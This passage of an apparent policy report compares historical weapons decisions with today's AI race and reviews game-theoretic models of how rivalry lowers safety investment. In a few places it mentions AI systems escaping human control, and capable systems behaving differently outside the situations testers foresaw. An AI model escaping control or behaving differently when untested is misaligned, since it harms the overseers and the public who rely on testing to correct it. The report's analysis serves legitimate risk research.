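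Truman's government had therefore assessed the danger in writing before he went ahead. He asked only about the Soviet Union. He could have made the same decision while believing the danger was real, so it fits the third position, that a rival's victory would be worse, or the fourth, that restraint would change nothing. His circumstances made both more persuasive. The physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that in the two years before the decision, communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union had blockaded West Berlin, and Mao's army had captured Beijing.

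Later evidence supports part of Truman's reasoning. Soviet physicists had begun studying a hydrogen bomb before he decided. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and would have carried on either way. If Sakharov was right, an unconditional promise would have achieved little. But nobody offered Moscow the mutual pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered it. York later argued that the United States could have waited safely, because it would have detected the first Soviet test and could have built its own bomb before Moscow had an arsenal. In that case restraint might have achieved little but also risked little, making the decision much closer than one would guess from a seven-minute meeting.

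Scientists continued to object after the announcement. The council of the Federation of American Scientists met on 5 February and called for a new high-level commission to rethink atomic policy. *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that Bethe wrote to Gordon Dean, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our National security". Neither the council's call nor Bethe's letter changed the decision. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design three years later. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

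Soviet leaders received a similar warning. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes an article drafted in 1954 by senior Soviet physicists, including Igor Kurchatov, the head of the bomb project. They wrote that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible across the whole planet. The draft went to the top leaders, who did not publish it. In March of that year, the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, had said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation. After colleagues attacked the statement, he said instead that such a war would destroy capitalism. Someone who read only the later speech would conclude that the Soviet leadership did not believe in the danger, even though its own scientists had just explained it.

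### Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 convention

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. His advisers thought that the country gained little from them because it had nuclear weapons, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Great powers have rarely given up a class of weapons during a rivalry without waiting for the other side, and this decision was much easier because the United States would lose little military strength.

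The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas give the fullest account in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and studied anthrax, plague and smallpox. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, but smallpox spreads easily and could have killed the people who released it.

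Rivalry gave Soviet officials a reason to cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about ending their own programme. They had no way to check, because the convention provided for no inspections. Nixon's decision to end the American programme did not lead Soviet officials to end theirs, partly because they did not believe he had done it.

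Only a small part of the Soviet state knew about its biological weapons programme, mainly the armed forces, the weapons ministries and a few senior party officials. Soviet diplomats defended the Biological Weapons Convention without knowing the full extent of the work it was supposed to prevent. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The accident clearly showed that the weapons endangered Soviet citizens, but the programme continued.

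Officials changed course only after outsiders found out about the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and the British and American ambassadors confronted the Soviet leadership in May 1990. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on the papers of a Central Committee official, describes a memorandum about the programme that Lev Zaikov, a Politburo member, sent to Mikhail Gorbachev the next day. Gorbachev's earlier role is disputed. Alibek claims that Gorbachev approved a plan to expand the programme in the 1980s. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop, though Western governments have doubted that all of it did.

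The papers from the Gorbachev years mostly concern secrecy, treaty obligations and preparations for foreign visitors. They contain little evidence that leaders weighed the programme's military value against the risk of a worldwide epidemic. Perhaps nobody raised the matter, or the relevant papers may be in Russia's military archives on the subject, which are still closed.

### Nuclear winter

In the early 1980s scientists realised that a nuclear war might kill most people outside the countries that fought it. Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated in 1982 that smoke from burning forests and cities could block out much of the sunlight. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a model of what they called nuclear winter, in which land temperatures fell far enough to ruin harvests across the northern hemisphere. Soviet researchers reached similar results with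 their own model.

If the theory was right, the danger had become a shared risk, meaning one that falls on every side no matter who causes it. A country that destroyed its enemy without being hit itself could still starve, so its leaders would have a reason not to strike even if they neither trusted the enemy nor feared its missiles.

President Ronald Reagan knew about the research. In a February 1985 interview with the New York Times, he mentioned nuclear winter, recalled a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July, and said that reputable scientists thought a war could wipe out the Earth as we know it. But he had already said in April 1982, before most of the work appeared, that nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, so the research may have strengthened his conviction but cannot have created it.

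In a report to Congress in March 1985, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear war could severely affect the climate but stressed how uncertain the effects were. It argued that this possibility strengthened the case for existing policy, including President Reagan's planned missile defence. On this reasoning, a country that wanted to avoid nuclear winter should build the weapons and defences that would deter a war. The argument is coherent, but it would have justified the same programmes even if scientists had never published research on nuclear winter.

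Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. This is the strongest direct testimony that the science influenced a leader, and it deserves some weight because he did cut weapons. But he was explaining, after leaving office, the decisions that had made him famous, and he had other motives for them. The arms race was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had shown him what radiation could do.

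In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. If fear of nuclear winter had guided the cuts, the two governments would probably have aimed for arsenals too small to cause one. Sagan thought that would mean cutting to perhaps a few hundred warheads. Both countries still hold several thousand. The historian Lawrence Badash concluded in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) that research on nuclear winter had little direct effect on policy.

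Scientific doubts made the risk of nuclear winter easier to ignore. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and predicted less severe cooling, which critics nicknamed "nuclear autumn". Later research has revived the concern, and Ord calls human extinction from nuclear winter "a live possibility", though how likely it is remains unknown. Unlike the 1942 question about the atmosphere, the disagreement among experts that policymakers faced in the 1980s was not quickly resolved by further calculation.

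### When great powers treat a danger as a threat to everyone

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why governments so rarely treat such dangers as threats to all humanity. His 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, starts from securitisation theory, which holds that a danger becomes a security issue when people with authority present it as a threat to survival and enough others accept that it justifies exceptional measures. Usually they present it as a threat to one country. Macrosecuritisation is the same process with humanity as the thing to protect.

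Sears found that attempts to do this have often failed, and he largely blamed rivalry between great powers. If the most powerful states agree that humanity is in danger, they can take joint measures that no small state or group of scientists could impose. But officials of states that distrust each other tend to see the same danger as a question of national security. They then fear that their rival has the technology, and believe that having more of it themselves will protect them.

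The nuclear arms race after 1945 fits this account closely. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto over punishment for violations, so the plan failed. Three years later, advocates of the hydrogen bomb could point to a Soviet atomic bomb. Each government reasonably feared what would happen if it gave way first.

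Rivalry may not fully explain why the Baruch Plan failed. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the plan for lessons about newer technologies, and they write that policymaking may look more like "muddling through" than clear strategy. They describe a public that could press for cooperation but was poorly informed and easy to manipulate, and experts who needed political skill to have any influence. Under such conditions, a proposal could fail even if the governments involved wanted it to succeed.

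The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case for Sears's explanation, because the rivals did agree. They signed a treaty that was, in the words of its preamble, "for the sake of all mankind", and the Soviet Union broke it for two decades. A defender of his view could reply that Soviet leaders signed the text without ever accepting the judgement about the danger behind it. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since any failed agreement could then count as insincere.

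It is also hard to tell whether agreement about the danger led to good relations or followed from them. Reagan and Gorbachev spoke more alike about nuclear war as they came to trust each other, and cooperating may have made the danger easier to admit. In September 1987, almost three months before the intermediate-range missile treaty, governments agreed in Montreal to limit chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and both the American and Soviet governments signed. Substitutes were within reach and neither side's armed forces depended on the chemicals, so the ease of limiting them probably mattered as much as any shared sense of danger.

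### Whether these cases are typical

Four famous cases cannot show how often governments ignore a danger to humanity. Writers return to the atmosphere story because it is dramatic, and to the hydrogen bomb because the advisers who opposed it wrote well and were overruled. A danger that officials quietly examined and fixed would attract less attention, as would a warning that they dismissed and that turned out to be unfounded. The cases also come from countries that kept records and later released some of them, which is why much more is known about Truman's seven-minute meeting than about any comparable meeting in the Kremlin.

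The same problem affects lessons about expert predictions. Ord recalls that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and, by his own account, soon thought of the chain reaction that would make atomic power possible. Ord concludes that confident dismissals by famous scientists are weaker evidence than they seem. That is reasonable, but people rarely retell the cases in which experts dismissed an invention and it never worked.

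The cases show that a government can receive a clear written warning about a danger to humanity and go ahead, as Truman's did. News of a danger can also fail to reach elected leaders, as seems to have happened in 1942. These are reasons to doubt that the leaders of a government developing a dangerous technology must have decided that the danger was acceptable.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

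Physicists could calculate an answer to Teller's question before the test. They knew which reactions to fear, could compare the energy gained with the energy lost, and could assume the worst wherever they lacked data. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for loss of control over AI, one that would put an upper limit on the chance that people will be unable to correct a planned system. Developers can test systems for dangerous behaviour, but a test covers only the situations the testers thought of, and a capable system might behave differently in others.

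Without a calculation, people do not agree on what caution means. Ord describes this confusion at a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought it conservative to assume progress would be no faster than expected, while safety specialists thought it conservative to assume it would be faster. Fermi and Szilard had the same misunderstanding in 1939, when Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a chain reaction and Szilard thought it conservative to prepare for one.

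The risk estimates for AI are also much higher. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is over 30,000 times the three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton, though the comparison is limited because Bethe rejected Compton's supposed figure and nobody can verify Hubinger's. Trinity does not prove that scientists will knowingly gamble with the world, because by the time of the test the physicists who had done the calculations thought it carried no such risk. Few AI researchers who worry about extinction would claim the same confidence.

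Nuclear weapons mainly kill people when someone uses them. Leaders can keep thousands of them and avoid catastrophe by not firing, and the fear of retaliation gives them a reason not to. An AI system that escaped human control could cause harm without anyone deciding to attack, even if its developers were in a peaceful country and had no enemy in mind. The 1942 fear that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere is closer to this danger than the hydrogen bomb is, because a single mistake during development would have killed everyone, including the people who made it. The threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident, although a state might try to deter a rival from taking the risk by threatening to sabotage its project.

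The Super resembles AI more closely in its politics. Officials had to decide about a technology that did not yet work, could become much more powerful and might soon be in a rival's hands. They heard the same argument that American leaders now make about China, that the other side will build it anyway. But the committee could find no civilian use for the Super. AI may bring new medicines and economic growth, so a government that holds back on it gives up more than military power.

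An agreement on AI might also be harder to verify. Fermi and Rabi believed that instruments could detect a large nuclear test from abroad, so each side could have monitored the other without inspectors. Training an AI model produces no explosion to detect, and although it requires large data centres that are difficult to hide, an outsider cannot tell from the building what the computers are doing. AI is more like biological weapons in this respect, since legitimate and dangerous work can use the same equipment. The Soviet programme is a strong argument for including inspections in any AI treaty, and it also suggests that officials will assume the other side is cheating if they cannot inspect its work.

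Control over the work has also changed. The atomic bomb was a government project that employed about a thousandth of the American population at its peak, and the hydrogen bomb needed a president's approval. In 2022, Ord thought companies might take the place of competing national programmes, and he hoped the world would avoid the same arms-race dynamic. He was right about the companies, but his hope looks weaker since the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called military AI a race.

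An American company can train a more powerful model without the president's approval. The government can still decide whether to regulate, buy from or restrict the company, but it may never face a yes-or-no decision like the one Truman faced. Development continues if officials do nothing, so they can accept the danger without discussing it or recording why.

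## Models of how rivalry lowers investment in safety

A government can take the danger from AI fully into account and still help bring it about, because how cautious it can be without falling behind depends on what its rival does. Researchers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They build a model by specifying the players, what each can choose, what each knows, and how much each values every possible outcome. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

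Anyone who rejects the result has to reject an assumption or find a mistake in the mathematics. A model can show whether players who had thought carefully about the danger would still race, but it is not evidence of what officials think.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

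A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In terms of the rule that restraint is worthwhile if *d* × *C* > *r* × *L*, enmity is *L* (the loss from defeat) divided by *C* (the loss from catastrophe). A government that thinks extinction is ten times as bad as defeat has an enmity of 0.1.

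Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by some amount and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower must set its own safety below *s* − lead, so the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − lead. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. It therefore accepts defeat as long as

(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − lead,

which is the same as *s* ≤ lead ÷ *e*. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses

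*s* = lead ÷ *e*,

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. This is the rule in the original paper. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The follower loses, but it still limits how careful the leader can be, because it cuts its own safety until it has almost caught up. Since it expects to lose anyway, it could cut further without hurting its chances and force the leader to do the same. Assuming that the follower stops when it has almost caught up therefore gives the safest of several possible equilibria.

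If two governments both think extinction ten times as bad as defeat, and one is ahead by only 0.01, the leader chooses a safety of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Complete safety would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.1 to 1 and the follower's from 0.09 to 0.9. Neither government has ignored the danger or miscalculated. If real races work even roughly like this, an observer cannot infer from a reckless race that the governments in it gave extinction little weight.

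This result depends heavily on the assumption that precautions always slow development. That assumption fits long tests before release, which give a rival time to advance, better than it fits research that makes a system both more reliable and more useful.

### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability matters more than what a team can gain by skimping on safety. They compared three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

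The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *µ*, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than losing. But with *n* teams, it has a 1 in *n* chance of winning without the cut, in which case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk. The expected gain and expected loss balance when *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*). Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win without cutting safety, and so has less to lose by cutting it.

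The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge of the teams' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous, because teams that are close together find out that they are, and a small sacrifice of safety can then decide who wins. If skill matters little and enmity is low, however, it can be safer for all teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble with safety and a weak team seldom beats many others.

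In this model, lowering enmity always reduces the risk, unless the risk is already zero. The paper suggests that nations and groups could lower enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging their projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models what happens if companies promise in advance that the winner will give away part of its profits. If the winner had to give half its prize to causes that every company valued as highly as its own profits, an enmity of 1 would fall to 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, safety would double from 0.2 to 0.4. Governments could share medicines or revenue in the same way, but military superiority, which is what American officials say they fear losing, is much harder to share.

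### What changes when luck matters

In the Oxford model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. This makes a tiny cut in safety extremely valuable in a close race, which explains the 90% risk in the example above. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small performance advantage greatly increases the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. As the effect of luck disappears, the leader's safety again approaches lead ÷ *e*, so the original rule describes the most decisive race possible.

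Nobody has measured how much an advantage in the AI race raises a country's chance of winning it. If progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, the country with more chips can be fairly confident of winning. If progress depends on unpredictable ideas, a government that sacrifices safety to save a few weeks may not benefit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also reached a different conclusion about information, finding that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than private knowledge of one's own, except in highly decisive races. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and invest less in safety. A government that wanted to reduce the danger would therefore need to know how decisive the race was before deciding whether openness would help.

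Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race then becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety precautions matter, because losers tend to be weaker competitors, who cut more corners, and because each side can leave some of the work of preventing disaster to the other. This version fits loss of control better, since an AI system could escape from the second-best laboratory as well as from the best.

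### Deploying now or waiting

Teams in these models choose their level of safety once, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait while they learn how to make a technology safer. Each state's knowledge grows in steps, at a pace that depends on luck. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge before its rival wins can deploy with no risk of disaster.

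A state that is hopelessly behind usually waits, because deploying a risky AI system would hardly help it. A state level with its rival can hope to win with the version it understands. The danger comes from what Stafford and colleagues call a frustrated laggard, a state that is behind but would have a decent chance of winning if it deployed its riskiest version immediately. The leader may respond by deploying early itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. American officials who regard China as the more careless developer could justify haste with the same reasoning.

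Whether a close race is safer depends mainly on the product of enmity and the chance that the less advanced technology works. When this product is high, the risk falls if the follower catches up. When it is moderate, the follower does not gamble while behind, and the risk rises if the follower catches up. When it is low enough, both states wait until the technology is safe. These results hold under particular conditions on the pace of progress and the risk of each version, so they cannot show which of these possibilities describes the United States and China.

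Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version available to them if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. If the chance is above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one of them is ahead. Research that cut the chance from 25% to 15% would therefore lead both to deploy, making the race more dangerous overall.

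This only somewhat weakens the case that governments have little to lose by paying for safety research. If enmity is high, states may already be deploying their riskiest systems, so research that makes those systems safer reduces the danger. A large enough improvement in safety also reduces the danger at any level of enmity. The harm comes from partial progress that makes a dangerous system look acceptable, which is a good reason to tell decision-makers how much risk remains.

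In the model, waiting eventually makes the technology completely safe. No one knows whether that is true of superintelligence, but the researchers found largely similar results in a version where no level of knowledge makes the technology completely safe.

### When companies do the racing

Companies build most advanced AI, and several of them are American, so the United States has a race among its own companies as well as one with China. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the industry's total resources are fixed, having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

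Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. In markets below that size, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but in larger ones they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value, because a firm that holds back does not stop the others. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. They find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances. A government that encourages many domestic companies to compete may therefore be raising the danger even if its policy towards China never changes.

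In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tried to quantify such a race. Gan's starting assumptions came from an existing scenario, in which three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. In the model, if a common rule bound all three companies, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could choose its own speed, the chance would fall only to about 54%.

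The exact figures are not very reliable, because the fall to 4% depends on assuming that safety researchers learn steadily, so that each extra year removes almost two-thirds of the remaining danger at every later stage. But the comparison is useful for judging the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised audits but no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

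In the model, a company that slows down alone achieves something, but much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Governments that think their own restraint would change nothing could cite this result, though it only partly supports them. How rivals respond also depends on how the prize is divided.

Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every discovery immediately, because none could then get ahead. Information is dangerous in the Oxford model, but the teams there learn only how capable their rivals are and don't receive their discoveries. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research secret, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

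The players in all these models calculate their best choice. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead studied developers who copy whoever is doing well. Suppose that ignoring safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast in a short race. If the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, the developers would do better as a group by being safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. It becomes less common when a few developers have many more connections than the rest, because they influence many others. A disaster wipes out only the risk-takers' gains, so it is closer to a commercial failure than to extinction. The results still suggest that developers can fall into a dangerous race without calculating their best choice.

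### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people who fear superintelligence also want the United States to stay as far ahead of China as possible. They argue that a country with a large lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous without losing that lead. Dario Amodei's proposal of September 2026 was based on this argument. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reprints a 2024 passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that any arms control equilibrium would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race.

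The Oxford model supports this argument. Safety equals the lead divided by enmity (*e*), so a leader that doubles its lead doubles its safety, until safety is complete. But the lead has to be large compared with the delay that precautions cause. If complete precautions would delay AI by two years, the one-year lead that Trump claims would count as 0.5 in the model, which is enough for complete safety if enmity is 0.5 and for half of it if enmity is 1. If they would delay AI by ten years, the same lead would count as only 0.1. Nobody knows which delay is closer to the truth, so the length of a lead in months is a poor guide to how much safety it would allow.

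A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. In the model it always does, because it wants only to win and avoid disaster. A real government might instead use its lead to gain more military power, and a company might use it to win customers. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax, as Trump has called it, has no reason to use a lead for precautions. Stafford and colleagues add that a country with a temporary advantage may take greater risks to use it before it disappears.

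Attempts to extend the lead may also change the rival's behaviour. The Oxford model assumes that all teams have the same enmity, but in a two-team race only the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety. Suppose the United States extended its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by restricting chip exports, and this alarmed China so much that its enmity rose from 0.5 to 1. American safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 despite the larger lead.

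China's drive to make its own advanced chips may partly be a response to US export controls, although catching up was already official policy in 2018. The controls could still increase the US lead even if they make China try harder, but people who defend them as a way to improve safety should consider both effects.

A larger lead could also turn the country behind into a frustrated laggard, and China, which has capable models of its own, might be one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among people playing a race game. If the lead grew much further, China might give up the gamble, but it could become more reckless first. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders might make such a race safer by helping either side, but they caution against treating their results as general advice to widen or narrow gaps.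 They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity or dissuade both sides from deploying the riskiest technology.

Even a leader that spends its whole lead on safety makes only its own systems safer. Unless its AI ends the race, the follower will build a comparable system some months later, with fewer precautions. The case for a lead is therefore strongest if the leader also uses the time to seek an agreement, or shares what it learns about safety.

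### The case for going faster

Most of these models assume that countries develop AI faster by giving up some safety. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable. She is mainly concerned with war between great powers. In her view, the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what they intend.

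Her argument builds on the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence and another, unable to tell whether it is preparing to attack, arms in response. Between 1945 and 1962, she writes, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises, including in Berlin and Cuba. AI could be worse because progress happens in private code and data centres, which are harder to observe than missiles, and companies follow timetables that may differ from their governments'. If AGI arrived sooner, this period of uncertainty would be shorter. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid wars that begin with a misunderstanding.

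Kreps assumes that governments can roughly track their rivals' progress, for example through test results and the amount of computing power they use. She admits that deciding whether to share such information is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by keeping secrets whatever the other does, though both would prefer openness. She also concedes that AI systems could reinforce leaders' mistaken assumptions. She expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. If it comes within a few years, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and speeding up would shorten it by less.

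Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that competition makes developers cut corners on safety. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Outside testers had days or weeks with new models in 2025, whereas in 2023 companies sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of that change. His examples come from companies, but they bear more directly on the risk of losing control of AI than Kreps's argument, which would hold even if AI always obeyed its owners.

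In Gan's model, delay gives researchers more time to learn, but it also means more months with dangerous systems in use. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay could increase the total danger, so Kreps is right that slower development is not automatically safer. But her argument depends more on openness than on speed, and governments could disclose test results and computing power without building AGI any sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues support openness in all but the most decisive races, and their result does not require the race to go faster.

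## Models of whether a larger catastrophe slows the race

In some recent models, governments slow down if the catastrophe they risk is bad enough, but in others two governments race to the end however bad it would be. The results differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about what one side's restraint achieves while the other keeps racing.

### An example with two equal states

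A small example, created for this report with hypothetical numbers, shows how much depends on this assumption.

Two equally capable states each choose whether to race or pause. Each values winning at 1 and losing at 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races is certain to beat one that pauses, but racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by *C*.

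If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × *C*, compared with 0.5 for pausing. Racing is therefore better only if *C* is below about 2.3, meaning that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is less than about 2.3 times the drop from victory to defeat.

Suppose instead that the rival races, and that a second racer adds no risk. A state that joins the race gets half of the 85% chance of a safe victory, so racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15 × *C*. If it pauses, it loses the race and still faces the same 15% risk of catastrophe, so pausing is worth −0.15 × *C*. The catastrophe term is the same in both cases, so racing is better by 0.425 whether *C* is 1 or 1 million.

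This changes if a second racer raises the risk from 15% to 25%. Racing is then worth 0.375 − 0.25 × *C*, and pausing is better once *C* exceeds 3.75.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races, second racer adds no risk | Rival races, second racer raises risk to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of racing | 0.85 − 0.15 × *C* | 0.425 − 0.15 × *C* | 0.375 − 0.25 × *C* |
| Value of pausing | 0.5 | −0.15 × *C* | −0.15 × *C* |
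| Racing pays if | *C* is below 2.3 | always | *C* is below 3.75 |

In the rule that restraint is worthwhile if *d* × *C* > *r* × *L*, *d* is how much one's own restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe. If a rival is racing, *d* is zero when a second racer adds no risk, and 10 percentage points when a second racer raises the risk from 15% to 25%.

When *C* is below 2.3, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 2.3, if a second racer adds no risk, they are in a trust game, in which each prefers to do what it expects the other to do, so both racing and both pausing are equilibria. If a second racer raises the risk to 25%, they are in a trust game only until *C* reaches 3.75. Above that, each does better by pausing whatever the other does.

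In a trust game, a larger catastrophe lowers how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too, although the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice once the rival is racing. If *C* is 3, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 81% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 27% if *C* is 10, and to about 3% if *C* is 100. A government that thinks extinction is vastly worse than defeat should therefore be willing to pause even if it largely distrusts its rival, as long as the rival has not already decided to race.

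### When both sides might agree to hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND (2025), identifies the conditions that separate a prisoner's dilemma from a trust game. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI, which is worth *A* to that country and a smaller amount, *B*, to the other. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*.

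Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, so its expected gain is

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*).

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c*, and in a trust game (which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game) if it is smaller. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and 40 to the loser, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating a reckless one. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 60 = 12. If acceleration carried a 15% chance of catastrophe, mutual caution would be stable as long as the harm to each country from a catastrophe was greater than 80. That threshold is below the value of winning, and extinction would easily exceed it.

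In this model, both countries bear the full cost as soon as one accelerates, so neither can reduce it by holding back alone. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added risk. With enough added risk, it could become chicken, a game in which each side prefers to do the opposite of its rival, though they dismiss chicken as unrealistic. In the example with two equal states, if the second racer raised the risk to 40%, each would want to race against a pausing rival and pause against a racing one whenever *C* was between 1.2 and 2.3. A government in that position could gain by being the first to commit to racing, which would give it a worrying reason to declare publicly that it intends to win.

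Under the RAND model, a government that weighs the risk is justified in racing against a rival it expects to race, but it also has a strong reason to find out whether the rival would stop. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries would need ways to check on each other. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of restraint between rivals, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

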